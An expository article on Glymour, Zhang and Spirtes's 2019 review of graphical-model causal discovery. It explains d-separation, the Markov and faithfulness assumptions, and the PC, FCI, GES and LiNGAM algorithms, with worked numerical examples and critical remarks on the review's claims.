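# Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes's 2019 Review of Causal Discovery Methods

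## The review, and the causal graphs it relies on

Causal discovery is the attempt to infer from data which variables cause which. The data are usually observational, meaning that they come from a system no experimenter has interfered with. In *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019) survey about thirty years of computer methods for this task. The article appeared on 4 June 2019 in the statistical genetics and methodology section of *Frontiers in Genetics*. They wrote it for working scientists, especially biologists, and it ends with practical advice on choosing and using the methods.

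All three authors worked in the philosophy department at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, which is unusual for a genetics paper. Clark Glymour explains how this came about in a memoir for the university, *An Academic Biography*. Two mathematical sociologists, Hubert Blalock and Herbert Costner, had shown with a few simple examples that statistical patterns could distinguish between possible causal explanations. Glymour wondered whether an algorithm could do the same for any collection of data, and recruited three graduate students at the University of Pittsburgh, including Peter Spirtes, to try. When Carnegie Mellon wanted a philosophy department in 1984, Glymour agreed to build one, largely because he would be free to hire those students and continue the project.

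The book that followed in 1993, *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, contains the axioms and several of the algorithms that the 2019 review presents. In it they acknowledge owing much to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work showed them how to connect causal structure with statistical independence in general. Kun Zhang has contributed mainly to a different family of methods, which use the behaviour of random noise. So Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes are in good part reviewing their own work. The PC algorithm is named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, and Zhang helped to develop the most general of the noise-based models in the review. They declare no commercial or financial conflict, but they have an intellectual stake, which is a reason to check their examples against the original studies.

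The review suits the genetics journal that published it. Glymour and colleagues trace the use of these models on gene expression to 2000, and report an "explosion" of new algorithms for biological data since. Biology also has the kind of problem these methods suit. Spirtes (2010), in *Introduction to Causal Inference*, points out that gene-expression measurements can involve tens of thousands of variables, with little background knowledge to narrow down the possible causes, and that nobody can run the many thousands of experiments needed to test them individually. The review is less clear about how widely biologists had adopted the methods by 2019. Glymour and colleagues describe them in the introduction as in "wide use" in systems biology, but in their closing advice they call the applications in biology "rather limited".

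### Why correlation is not enough

An experimenter tests whether a drug works by deciding who takes it, ideally at random. Such experiments are often too expensive or too slow, and sometimes unethical. Scientists have always relied partly on observation instead, and Glymour and colleagues cite Kepler, who derived his three laws from planetary observations alone. But observed associations can mislead, as an example from Spirtes shows.

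Suppose moderate drinkers of red wine have fewer heart attacks. An insurance company can use that fact to set premiums, because it only needs to predict who will fall ill. An epidemiologist deciding whether to encourage people to drink wine also needs to know whether the wine prevents heart attacks. Perhaps wealthier people both drink more wine and live more healthily, and the wine itself has no effect. For example, suppose half of all adults are well off, and 80% of them drink moderately, compared with 20% of the rest. Suppose also that 5% of the well off and 15% of the rest have heart attacks, whatever they drink. Then 7% of moderate drinkers have heart attacks, compared with 13% of other people, but persuading every adult to drink moderately would leave the overall rate at 10%.

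The first kind of number is a conditional probability, which anyone can estimate by observing the relevant part of the population. The epidemiologist needs what Spirtes calls a manipulated probability, which here is the chance of a heart attack when someone intervenes to set how much wine people drink. Spirtes and Zhang (2016), in *Causal discovery and inference*, describe the distinction as one between "seeing" and "doing".

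Getting from one to the other takes two steps. The first is to find the causal structure, or at least a set of structures that contains the true one. The second is to use a known structure and the data to calculate how large an effect some action would have. Much of what is called causal inference concerns only the second step. Sucar and Danks (2026), in *Causal Graphical Models and Their Applications*, contrast the graphical tradition, whose strength is structure, with the "potential outcomes" tradition, which concentrates on estimating quantities. The 2019 review covers the first step and refers readers elsewhere for most of the second.

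### What an arrow means

The structures are directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), in which arrows join variables from cause to effect and no path of arrows leads back to its start. Statisticians also use DAGs without any causal meaning, as a compact way to write down a probability distribution. For Glymour and colleagues, a graph is causal if it predicts the results of experiments. If the graph contains X → Y, then forcing X to vary while holding everything else in the graph fixed will make Y vary, and forcing Y to vary will not change X.

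A gas grill, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), makes this concrete. Three equations describe it:

- gas level = gas connected × knob setting
- flame = gas level × igniter
- how well the meat cooks = flame × meat on the grill

The knob and the flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the igniter is 1 if somebody has pressed it and 0 if not. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. Then somebody intervenes on the flame, fixing it at 1 by some means that bypasses the gas and the igniter. To work out what happens, we replace the equation for the flame with "flame = 1" and leave the other equations alone. The meat comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3, because changing the flame affects only the things the flame causes. In the graph, the intervention removes the arrows that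 pointed into the flame.

If nobody has pressed the grill's igniter, changing the gas level does not affect the flame. So an arrow from X to Y requires only that changing X would change Y at *some* setting of the other variables. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables are in the graph. The knob affects the flame through the gas level, but in a graph that left out the gas level, the arrow would run straight from knob to flame.

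These methods are hard to test because a causal graph predicts what would happen under intervention. As Spirtes notes, new observational data therefore generally cannot confirm a graph, even an accurate one.

### Chains, common causes and colliders

To learn a graph from observations, one has to know what traces it leaves in them. Three small patterns do most of the work.

In a chain, X → Y → Z, X affects Z through Y, as the knob affects the flame through the gas level. The knob setting helps us predict the flame, but once we know the gas level, it doesn't improve the prediction. X and Z are then *conditionally independent* given Y, meaning that once we know Y, neither helps us predict the other.

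In a common cause structure, X ← Y → Z, one variable affects two others. In the wine example, wealth affects both drinking and heart attacks. Drinking wine predicts heart attacks in the population as a whole, but not among people of the same wealth. Here too, X and Z are dependent but become independent given Y.

A collider works the other way round. In X → Y ← Z, two arrows meet at Y, and X and Z are independent until we learn the value of Y, which makes them dependent. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines give the example of a battery and a switch that together light a bulb. Knowing whether the battery is charged doesn't help us predict whether the switch is on. But if the bulb is dark and the switch is on, the battery must be flat.

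Researchers can condition on a collider without noticing. Spirtes and Zhang imagine a population in which intelligence and sex are unrelated, but only the most intelligent women go to graduate school, while men with a wider range of intelligence go. In a sample of graduate students, intelligence and sex will be associated, because everyone in the sample has the same value of a collider, attending graduate school.

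*D-separation* is the rule that extends these patterns to graphs of any size. A path is any sequence of distinct variables in which each is joined to the next by an arrow, whichever way the arrows point. Take three sets of variables, X, Y and S, with no members in common. S *blocks* a path if either of the following holds:

1. some variable on the path that is not a collider belongs to S;
2. some variable on the path is a collider, and neither it nor any of its effects, direct or indirect, belongs to S.

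S d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. The mention of effects in the second condition matters. If the bulb casts a strip of light under the door, for example, somebody in the corridor who knows the switch is on but sees no light can work out that the battery is flat without seeing the bulb.

### Two assumptions that tie graphs to data

D-separation is a property of a graph, and connecting it to data requires assumptions. Most of the methods in the review that search by conditional independence need two such assumptions.

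The first is the *causal Markov assumption*: every variable is independent of its non-effects, given its direct causes. It applies when the graph leaves out no common cause of the variables in it. An equivalent statement is that whenever S d-separates X from Y in the true graph, X and Y are independent given S in the population. Another is that the joint probability of all the variables breaks up into one factor for each variable given its direct causes. For wealth (S), wine (W) and heart attacks (H), that is

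P(S, W, H) = P(S) × P(W | S) × P(H | S).

This allows prediction once the graph is known. Making everybody drink red wine replaces the middle factor, which describes how people come to drink, and leaves the other two unchanged. The predicted heart-attack rate is then the average of the rates in the two halves of the population, 5% and 15%, which is the 10% from the earlier example.

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines prove that the Markov assumption holds in any system where each variable is a fixed function of its causes, so long as the outside influences are independent of one another. They also appeal to ordinary practice, and their best argument concerns randomised trials. If a coin toss decides who takes a drug, nothing else causes anyone to take it. By the Markov assumption, recovery can then be associated with taking the drug only if the drug affects recovery. Without some such principle,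 it is hard to see what would justify drawing a causal conclusion from a trial.

The assumption does have exceptions. Yearly GDP is associated with January's GDP because it includes January's GDP by definition, not because either causes the other. Controlling for a common cause that is measured too coarsely, as only "high" or "low", will not remove all of the association between its effects. In quantum physics, certain pairs of particles are correlated although no ordinary common cause explains the correlation. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that the assumption can fail wherever causes are irreducibly probabilistic, and Daniel Hausman and James Woodward have defended it against her argument. For most biological data, missing common causes are surely the more pressing worry.

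The Markov assumption only ever implies independence. It never implies that two variables *are* associated, so a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables is compatible with any data whatever. Hence the second assumption, *faithfulness*: the data show no conditional independences beyond those the causal graph implies. (Glymour and colleagues write at this point that d-separation provides "necessary but not sufficient conditions" for conditional independence. They have the two terms the wrong way round. Given the Markov assumption, d-separation is sufficient for independence, and it is not necessary, because a population may contain extra independences, as their own next sentence explains.)

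Faithfulness fails if X raises Z by one route and lowers it by another, and the effects cancel exactly. Spirtes and Zhang think it reasonable to set such cases aside unless there is evidence for them. A graph with no connection between X and Z explains their independence by its structure and has fewer adjustable parameters, while the rival explanation requires a coincidence. In linear systems, that coincidence has probability zero, given a smooth probability distribution over the possible effect strengths. This argument concerns exact cancellation in a whole population, so it is less reassuring when the sample is small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats faithfulness as a methodological preference among explanations, not as a truth about causation.

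### Graphs that the data cannot tell apart

Even with both assumptions in place and unlimited data, independence tests may leave several graphs standing. All the DAGs that imply the same conditional independences form a *Markov equivalence class*. The smallest interesting case has three variables:

X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z, X ← Y → Z.

In each of them X and Z are dependent, and independent given Y. A line of algebra shows that the match is complete. Because P(X)P(Y | X) and P(Y)P(X | Y) are two ways of writing the joint probability of X and Y, and the same goes for Y and Z,

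P(X)P(Y | X)P(Z | Y) = P(Y)P(X | Y)P(Z | Y) = P(Z)P(Y | Z)P(X | Y).

The first expression belongs to the first chain, the second to the common cause and the third to the reversed chain. Any distribution that fits one graph fits all three. An experiment that forced Y to change would distinguish them, because it would alter only Z in the first chain, only X in the reversed chain, and both X and Z in the common-cause graph.

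The collider X → Y ← Z is not in the class. It produces the opposite pattern, in which X and Z are independent but become dependent given Y. If the data show that pattern and there is no confounder (an unmeasured common cause of two measured variables), the collider is the only three-variable DAG that fits, so we can infer two causal directions from observation alone. The main idea, according to *Theory of Causation*, the Carnegie Mellon University philosophy department's account of its research, is that correlation cannot determine the causal relationship between two variables but can sometimes do so among three or more. If confounders are possible, the conclusion is weaker, because hidden causes shared by X and Y, and by Y and Z, would produce the same pattern.

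In larger graphs, independence tests can often determine the direction of some arrows but not others. Spirtes gives the example of A → B ← C ← D and A → B ← C → D. The tests can establish the collider at B, but not the direction of the arrow between C and D. If all the effects are linear and all the noise is Gaussian (following the bell curve), nothing else in the data can determine that direction either. If the effects are linear and at most one noise term is Gaussian, the two graphs produce different data, so the direction can be found.

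A search can therefore use two sources of information: the pattern of conditional independences, which leads to an equivalence class, and the noise. A *functional causal model* expresses an effect as a function of its direct causes and a noise term independent of them. Under suitable restrictions, such a model fits in the true direction but not in reverse. The review's abstract lists three families of methods: constraint-based, score-based, and those based on functional causal models. In their conclusion, Glymour and colleagues group the first two together because testing independences one at a time and scoring whole graphs for fit both normally end in an equivalence class.

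## Searching by conditional independence and by score

Four variables can form 543 different DAGs, and ten can form more than four billion billion. No computer can try them all, so a search must rule out most of them without examining them. Constraint-based methods do this by testing for conditional independence. Score-based methods start from one graph and keep making whichever small change most improves the fit.

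### The PC algorithm, step by step

Glymour and colleagues illustrate PC with the graph X → Z ← Y, Z → W. To put numbers on it, suppose that

- Z = X + Y + noise
- W = Z + noise

and that X, Y and the two noise terms are independent, each with a variance of 1. X and W then have a correlation of 0.5, which falls to 0 once we control for Z, as in any chain. X and Y have a correlation of 0, which becomes −0.5 once we control for Z, because Z is a collider. (A correlation after controlling for other variables is called a *partial correlation*.)

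PC has the data but not the equations. It proceeds as follows:

1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected edge. Four variables give six edges.
2. Delete the edge between any two variables that are independent outright. X–Y goes.
3. For each pair still joined, look for a single neighbour of either variable that makes the two independent. Z does this for X and W, and for Y and W, so both edges go. X–Z, Y–Z and Z–W remain.
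4. Try sets of two neighbours, then three, until no pair has enough neighbours left. Nothing more goes here.
5. Find the colliders. Wherever two unjoined variables share a neighbour, check whether PC needed that neighbour to separate them. It separated X from Y without using Z, so Z is a collider: X → Z ← Y. It did need Z to separate X from W, so Z is not a collider between those two.
6. Direct any edge that now has only one possible direction. W → Z would make Z a collider between X and W, which step 5 excluded. So Z → W.

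PC has recovered the whole graph. Its deletions rely on the Markov and faithfulness assumptions, which imply that, if there are no confounders, two variables are directly connected exactly when no set of the others makes them independent. PC only needs to try sets of neighbours, because if two variables are not directly connected, the direct causes of one of them always make the pair independent. This keeps the number of tests low enough to handle tens of thousands of variables when the graph is sparse, but the number becomes very large when the graph is dense.

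Biologists often draw a simpler network that joins two variables whenever they remain correlated after controlling for all the others. This network would join X and Y because their partial correlation is −0.5, even though neither affects the other.

### FCI and hidden common causes

FCI (Fast Causal Inference) drops PC's assumption that there are no confounders. In the review's example, U is unmeasured:

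X → Y ← U → Z ← W

FCI begins as PC does. It deletes the edges X–Z, X–W and Y–W because each of those pairs is independent, which leaves X–Y–Z–W. X and Z are independent without conditioning on Y, so Y is a collider, and the edge between Y and Z gets an arrowhead at Y. Likewise, Y and W are independent without conditioning on Z, so Z is a collider and the same edge gets an arrowhead at Z, giving Y ↔ Z. An arrowhead at a variable means that this variable does not cause the one at the other end, so neither Y nor Z causes the other. Since they stay associated whatever we condition on, they must share an unmeasured cause.

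The other two edges end in small circles at X and W. A circle means the end could be an arrowhead or a tail. X may cause Y, share an unmeasured cause with it, or both. No method that uses only conditional independence can distinguish these possibilities.

FCI can also rule out confounders. Suppose a hidden variable L affected both Z and W in the PC example. Z would then be a collider on the path X → Z ← L → W, so conditioning on Z would make X and W dependent. But X and W are independent given Z, so there is no such L.

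When there are hidden variables, the neighbours of two unconnected variables may not be enough to separate them, so FCI has to try sets that include more distant variables. According to Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, the computation grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. Running more tests also leads to more mistakes. Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes (2025) write in *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* that FCI's testing often produces false independences, missing or extra edges, and unreliable directions.

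### GES: climbing by score

Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) starts with no edges and judges each change by a score, usually the Bayesian Information Criterion:

BIC = ln L − (k/2) ln n

Here L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the graph, k is the number of adjustable parameters and n is the sample size. (Many authors multiply the whole expression by −2 and look for the lowest value.) The first term rewards fit, and the second charges for complexity. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, adding an arrow changes the score by

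−(n/2) ln(1 − r²) − ½ ln n,

where r is the partial correlation between the two variables, given the other direct causes of the variable at the arrow's head.

Glymour and colleagues don't illustrate GES, because the steps it takes depend on the strengths of the associations. With the strengths given above and 100 observations whose correlations match the true ones, the forward phase first joins Z and W, which raises the score the most, by 67.0. It then joins X and Z, for a gain of 18.0 (joining Y and Z would do equally well). Next it adds Y → Z alongside X → Z, for a gain of 32.4. This gain is larger because X already accounts for some of the variation in Z, so Y's contribution stands out more clearly. The two arrows make Z a collider, which also settles the direction of Z → W. Any further arrow would lower the score by 2.3 without improving the fit, so the forward phase ends at the true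 graph.

The backward phase then deletes edges one at a time as long as each deletion raises the score. Here it finds nothing to delete. In larger graphs, an edge that the forward phase added early between two indirectly connected variables can become redundant once edges link the variables in between. After every move, GES replaces its graph with the whole equivalence class, which leaves open any edge direction that the data have not yet determined.

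With unlimited data, GES and PC arrive at the same equivalence class under nearly the same assumptions, but they can disagree on real samples. PC never revisits a deleted edge, so an early mistake affects the later steps, while GES scores each change by its effect on the fit of the whole graph.

GFCI is a hybrid of GES and FCI. It runs GES as if there were no confounders, uses independence tests to remove surplus edges, and then directs the remaining edges as FCI does. The FCI example shows why this works. No DAG over X, Y, Z and W alone has exactly the right independences, so GES has to include an extra edge, perhaps X–Z. A test then shows that X and Z are independent, and GFCI deletes the edge. In many simulations GFCI has been more accurate than FCI. The manual for Tetrad, the Carnegie Mellon group's software, describes GFCI as the template for three newer algorithms.

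Glymour and colleagues wrote that there was "as yet no GES style algorithm for cases with unknown confounders". This was too strong, unless "GES style" means a search that moves between equivalence classes and provably ends at the right one. In 2016, Sofia Triantafillou and Ioannis Tsamardinos had published a greedy, score-based search that allows for confounders. Dong, Ng and colleagues (2025), who include Spirtes and Kun Zhang, list it among several earlier methods in *Score-Based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed Causal Models*.

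Dong and colleagues nevertheless call their method the first, and the claim is defensible as they word it. Nearly all earlier methods find relations only among the measured variables. Theirs also recovers where the hidden variables belong in the graph, up to an equivalence class, and they prove that it succeeds given enough data. It assumes linear effects, Gaussian noise, and measured variables that are all effects of hidden ones, with at least two measured variables for every hidden one. These assumptions suit a questionnaire in which several answers reflect one underlying trait, but not the review's FCI example, where X and W have no hidden causes. For nonlinear effects, Que, Matsushima and Yamanishi (2026), in *LNML-based Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders*, offer a greedy search that can flag possible confounders, but they report that it has trouble distinguishing real ones.

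### Deciding whether two variables are independent

So far PC and FCI have had perfect knowledge of which variables are independent. In practice they have to test. The usual test for continuous data, Fisher's Z, takes the sample partial correlation r, given a set of s other variables, and computes

√(n − s − 3) × |½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))|.

If the result exceeds 1.96, the test rejects independence at the 5% level. With 47 observations and no control variables, the test does not distinguish correlations weaker than about 0.29 from zero. Controlling for ten variables raises that threshold to about 0.32.

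Fisher's Z is only reliable when effects are linear and noise is Gaussian. Averin and colleagues sort the available tests into six families:

| Family | Method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation | Checks whether the partial correlation is zero | Can miss nonlinear dependence |
| Contingency table | Compares counts of categorical data with those expected under independence | Runs out of data as the categories multiply |
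| Regression | Checks whether X helps predict Y once the other variables are in the model | Needs the right form of model |
| Nearest neighbour | Estimates shared information from distances between data points | Needs large samples, and is slow |
| Kernel | Looks for dependence of any shape after removing the other variables' influence | Computing time for the standard version grows with the cube of the sample size |
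| Machine learning | Predicts X and Y from the other variables and compares the errors | Little tested inside causal searches |

Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2020 that a conditional independence test that controls its false-alarm rate for every continuous distribution has no power to detect any dependence. Every useful test therefore has to assume something about the data. The review's comparison table lists PC and FCI as needing no specific assumptions about distributions, which is true of the algorithms but not of the tests they rely on.

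A test that wrongly finds a dependence leaves an extra edge in the graph, while a test that misses one deletes a real edge and may also reverse arrows elsewhere, because PC looks for colliders among the variables it has separated. A single search may run thousands of tests, and most software does not correct for their number. Averin and colleagues know of no way to calculate how likely the whole graph is to be right from the power of the individual tests. They explain that users adjust the significance level to make the graph denser or sparser and do not treat it as an error rate.

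### When causes cancel out

Even a perfect independence test would not help if faithfulness failed. Suppose X affects Y with strength 0.5, Y affects Z with strength 0.8, and X also affects Z directly with strength −0.4. The indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which cancels the direct effect, so X and Z are independent.

PC deletes the edge X–Z. Because it separated X from Z without conditioning on Y, it makes Y a collider, X → Y ← Z. This graph omits the true arrow X → Z and reverses Y → Z. It implies that intervening on Y would not change Z, but raising Y by one unit raises Z by 0.8. More observational data would never reveal the mistake, because X → Y ← Z implies exactly the independences that the data show.

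Near-cancellation is likely enough to worry about, even if exact cancellation may not be. If −0.4 is changed to −0.38, and X and the noise terms have a variance of 1, faithfulness now holds, but the correlation between X and Z is only 0.016. With 1,000 observations, Fisher's Z would miss it about 92% of the time, and PC would usually return the same wrong graph. A 50% chance of detecting it would require nearly 16,000 observations. With unlimited data, PC would return a correct but not very informative graph, with all three variables joined and none of the edges directed.

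PC is *pointwise consistent*, which means that for any particular faithful model, the probability of error shrinks to zero as the sample grows. *Uniform consistency* requires the highest error probability across all the permitted models to shrink to zero. PC does not achieve that, because at any sample size some faithful model is so close to cancellation that PC is likely to get it wrong. So without knowing more about the system, nobody can name a sample size at which PC's error rate is below, say, 5%. Glymour and colleagues acknowledge this. In 2003 James Robins, Richard Scheines, Larry Wasserman and Spirtes proved that no method can be uniformly consistent under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions alone, even without confounders.

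One reply is to make a stronger assumption, *strong faithfulness*, which requires every partial correlation that isn't zero to exceed some minimum size. Markus Kalisch and Peter Bühlmann showed in 2007 that PC is uniformly consistent for linear Gaussian systems under this assumption, if the graph doesn't grow too fast with the sample. But a system with many variables has very many partial correlations, and later work by Caroline Uhler and others suggests that at least one that isn't zero will probably fall below the minimum.

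Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, ask for less. (This is Jiji Zhang, not the review's Kun Zhang.) Their assumption restricts only triangles, meaning three variables that are all directly connected. If X affects Z directly with strength e, and Y is the third variable, then

|partial correlation of X and Z| ≥ k × |e|

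whatever else we control for, provided that we leave Y out if it is not a collider between X and Z, and include it if it is. The constant k is a small positive number, and the variables are on a standard scale. In the near-cancellation example the correlation is about 5.3% of the direct effect, so k = 0.1 excludes that model and k = 0.05 allows it. Weak effects are acceptable, as long as other routes do not nearly cancel them.

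In exchange, their method may answer "unknown" or overlook a connection with a small enough effect. It also needs more computation than PC and larger conditioning sets, which weaken the tests. The proof covers linear Gaussian systems with a fixed number of variables and no confounders. Spirtes and Zhang admit that it is unclear whether their assumption is much more likely to hold in practice. In *The Evaluation of Discovery* (2019), Ramsey and two of the review's authors, Zhang and Glymour, call it the only search algorithm they know of with a proof of uniform consistency, but say it can handle only "a handful of variables". *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of non-Gaussian Causal Effects Under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2021) extends the result beyond Gaussian data but leaves confounders as an open problem. The theory therefore provides no error rates for searches as large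 as biologists want, so experiments have to show how often the answers are right.

### A test on flowering time

The review describes one such experiment, on the small flowering plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*. In *Causal stability ranking*, Stekhoven, Moraes and colleagues (2012) looked for genes that influence when the plant flowers. They had 47 samples from naturally occurring strains, each with activity measurements for 21,326 genes.

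They drew half the samples at random, ran PC, and calculated the size of each gene's effect on flowering time under every DAG in the equivalence class. The smallest of these effects gave a cautious lower bound for the gene. They repeated this 100 times and ranked the genes by how often they came near the top. The repetition was necessary because each run had only 23 samples, too few for a correlation of 0.4 to be significant at the 5% level under Fisher's Z test.

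Five of the top 25 genes were already known to regulate flowering. Three of those five appear in a curated list of 119 flowering genes, while 25 genes picked at random would include an average of 0.14 from that list. Stekhoven and colleagues put the probability of getting three by chance at below 1 in 100,000. Their counts imply a probability nearer 1 in 3,000, which is still strong evidence that the ranking found real regulators.

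To look for new genes that affect flowering time, the researchers selected the 13 other genes in the top 25 for which mutant seeds were available. Poor seed viability reduced these to nine. Four of the nine mutants flowered at a significantly different time from ordinary plants, and the review describes the corresponding genes as "novel genes found to cause time to flowering".

The review omits how lenient the criterion was. Stekhoven and colleagues measured days to flowering under short days, days to flowering under long days, and the number of leaves under long days. A gene passed if any of these differed at the 5% level. They ran 21 tests and chose not to correct for multiple testing because their samples were small. If none of the nine genes had any effect, about one would have passed by chance. Four or more would have passed only about 1% of the time if the tests were independent, so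 chance probably does not explain the whole result. But the lowest of the 21 p-values is 0.02, and a standard correction would require about 0.002, so the experiment does not establish an effect for any individual gene among the four.

Stekhoven and colleagues also didn't test mutants of randomly chosen genes, so we don't know how many of those would have flowered early or late. Their second dataset, on yeast, does include a comparison. They ranked genes using 63 samples from undisturbed yeast, then checked the predictions against 234 experiments that had altered individual genes. Their method found more of the largest effects than ranking by correlation or by two standard forms of regression. Even so, they recommend it for choosing which experiments to run, and say it cannot confirm causes, because nobody can check its assumptions.

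## Finding the direction of cause from the noise

When X and Y are the only variables, independence tests cannot show which one is the cause, because there is no third variable to condition on. Functional causal models instead use the noise, which is the variation in an effect that its causes do not explain. The noise is independent of the true cause. If we fit the model backwards, the leftover variation usually depends on the supposed cause, and we can use this dependence to identify the wrong direction.

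### An example with two coins

Toss two fair coins and score each one +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Call the first coin X and the second the noise, and let Y = X + noise. Four outcomes are equally likely:

| X | Noise | Y | Error when predicting X from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Regression finds the line that best predicts one variable from another, and its errors are the *residuals*. Regressing Y on X gives the line Y = X, and the residual is the second coin, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y gives the line X = Y/2, with the residuals in the last column. These average zero at every value of Y, so they are uncorrelated with Y, but they are not independent of it. The residual is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and +1 or −1 when Y is 0. So the residuals are independent of the predictor only in the direction X →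 Y.

Testing for correlation would not reveal this, because regression always leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with the predictor. Comparing how well each variable predicts the other would not reveal it either, because each accounts for exactly half of the other's variance.

### Why Gaussian data fit both ways

Now suppose X and the noise are both Gaussian, each with a variance of 1. The backward residual is still (X − noise)/2 and still uncorrelated with Y. But jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the backward model fits perfectly, and the data can't show which direction is right.

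A plot of X against the noise shows why. The coins give the four corners of a square, while the Gaussian variables give a round cloud. Plotting Y against the backward residual gives the same points, apart from scale, on axes turned by 45 degrees. This turn changes how the square lies on the axes but leaves the round cloud looking the same.

The general result is the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which Ni (2026) explains in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. Y and the backward residual are both weighted sums of the cause and the noise, so a linear model is reversible only if the cause and the noise are both Gaussian.

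Even then, researchers can find the direction by assuming that all the noise terms have the same variance. The effect must then vary more than its cause, because it has the cause's influence as well as its own noise. But as Ni warns, this depends on the units of measurement, so switching one variable from metres to kilometres could reverse the answer.

### LiNGAM

The linear non-Gaussian acyclic model (LiNGAM), which Shohei Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006, extends this idea to many variables. It puts them in a vector **x** and writes

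**x** = B**x** + **e**, or equivalently **e** = (I − B)**x**.

Each entry of the matrix B is the direct effect of one variable on another, **e** contains the independent noise terms, and I is the identity matrix. Since there are no loops, the variables can be ordered so that every non-zero entry of B is below the diagonal. At most one noise term may be Gaussian, and there must be no confounders.

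The task is to find I − B without knowing **e**. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for a matrix W that makes the components of W**x** as independent as possible. It does so by making them as far from Gaussian as possible, because mixing independent variables tends to bring them closer to Gaussian. ICA cannot determine the order of W's rows or their scale. In the coin example it might return the rows (−2, 2) and (3, 0). The rest takes three steps:

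1. Reorder the rows so that there are no zeros on the diagonal. This gives (3, 0) and (−2, 2). If there are no loops, only one order works.
2. Divide each row by its diagonal entry, which gives (1, 0) and (−1, 1).
3. Subtract the result from I. This gives B, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). The 1 is the effect of X on Y.

LiNGAM does not need faithfulness. With non-Gaussian noise and enough data, it would recover all three arrows in the earlier example of cancelling effects, where PC went wrong. This works because the direct effect of X on Z has its own entry in B, even if another route cancels it.

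With many variables, ICA can return a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. A later version, DirectLiNGAM, avoids ICA. It uses each variable to predict each of the others and looks for one that is independent of the residuals from its predictions. That variable comes first in the causal order. DirectLiNGAM then removes its influence from the rest and repeats the search.

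### Curved effects and distorted measurements

The *additive noise model* replaces the straight line with a curve, so that Y = f(X) + noise. Curvature can reveal the direction of cause even when X and the noise are both Gaussian. Suppose Y = X² + noise, with X centred on zero. Positive and negative values of X are equally likely at any given Y, so the best prediction of X from Y is always 0. The residual is then X itself, which tends to be farther from 0 when Y is larger.

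The *post-nonlinear model* adds a second function:

Y = f₂(f₁(X) + noise), where f₂ is invertible.

The outer function can represent distortion by a measuring instrument. The model also covers noise that multiplies the cause, since X × noise = exp(log X + log noise) when both are positive. To test X → Y, a program looks for functions l₁ and l₂ that make l₂(Y) − l₁(X) independent of X. It then repeats the search with X and Y exchanged.

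In *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model*, Zhang and Hyvärinen (2012) worked out when the model fits in both directions. They assumed that a backward model X = g₂(g₁(Y) + other noise) also holds, and derived what this requires of the distributions and functions. In the table, t is X with the distortion g₂ undone, and h is the function that turns t into f₁(X).

| | Noise | Distribution of t | h |
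|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gaussian | Gaussian | Linear |
| 2 | Log-mix-lin-exp | Log-mix-lin-exp | Linear |
| 3 | Log-mix-lin-exp | One-sided asymptotically exponential, but not log-mix-lin-exp | Always rising or always falling, and flattening out at one end |
| 4 | Log-mix-lin-exp | Generalised mixture of two exponentials | As in 3 |
| 5 | Generalised mixture of two exponentials | Two-sided asymptotically exponential | As in 3 |

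A log-mix-lin-exp variable v has a log density of the form c₁exp(c₂v) + c₃v + c₄. A generalised mixture of two exponentials has a density proportional to (c₁exp(c₂v) + c₃exp(c₄v)) raised to some power. A variable is asymptotically exponential if the slope of its log density approaches a non-zero constant in one or both tails.

These combinations are rare. If the noise has none of the three shapes in the second column, or if f₁ is not invertible, only one direction fits. The proof assumes smooth functions and densities, and noise that can take any value.

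If we allow the effect to be any function of the cause and the noise, models in both directions fit every dataset. In the coin example, take as the noise a third fair coin V that is independent of Y. Let X = Y/2 when Y is 2 or −2, and X = V when Y is 0. This backward model reproduces all four outcomes with the right probabilities. Spirtes and Zhang describe a construction by Hyvärinen and Pajunen that does the same for any two continuous variables. We can rule out the backward model for the coins only by assuming that noise is *added* to the effect of the cause. Inferring the direction therefore always depends partly on an assumption about the form of the equation.

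Flexible functions also make estimation harder. Glymour and colleagues report that nonlinear methods can handle only dozens of variables, compared with thousands for the fastest linear ones. For larger nonlinear problems, Zhang and Hyvärinen suggest first finding the equivalence class with independence tests, then using the noise only to orient the edges that remain undirected.

### Nearly Gaussian data

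Glymour and colleagues defend LiNGAM's main assumption with a theorem by Harald Cramér. A sum of independent variables can be exactly Gaussian only if every variable in it is Gaussian, so in a linear system a single non-Gaussian influence is enough to prevent a variable from being exactly Gaussian. They conclude that non-Gaussian variables are "ubiquitous" wherever effects are linear.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that LiNGAM will work on real data, because a sum of many small influences can be very close to Gaussian. Suppose Y = X + noise, where X and the noise are each the sum of 12 independent variables spread evenly over the same range. The correlation between the square of Y and the square of the backward residual is then about −0.026, compared with −1 in the coin example. A test based on this correlation would need nearly 6,000 observations for a 50% chance of detecting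 the dependence.

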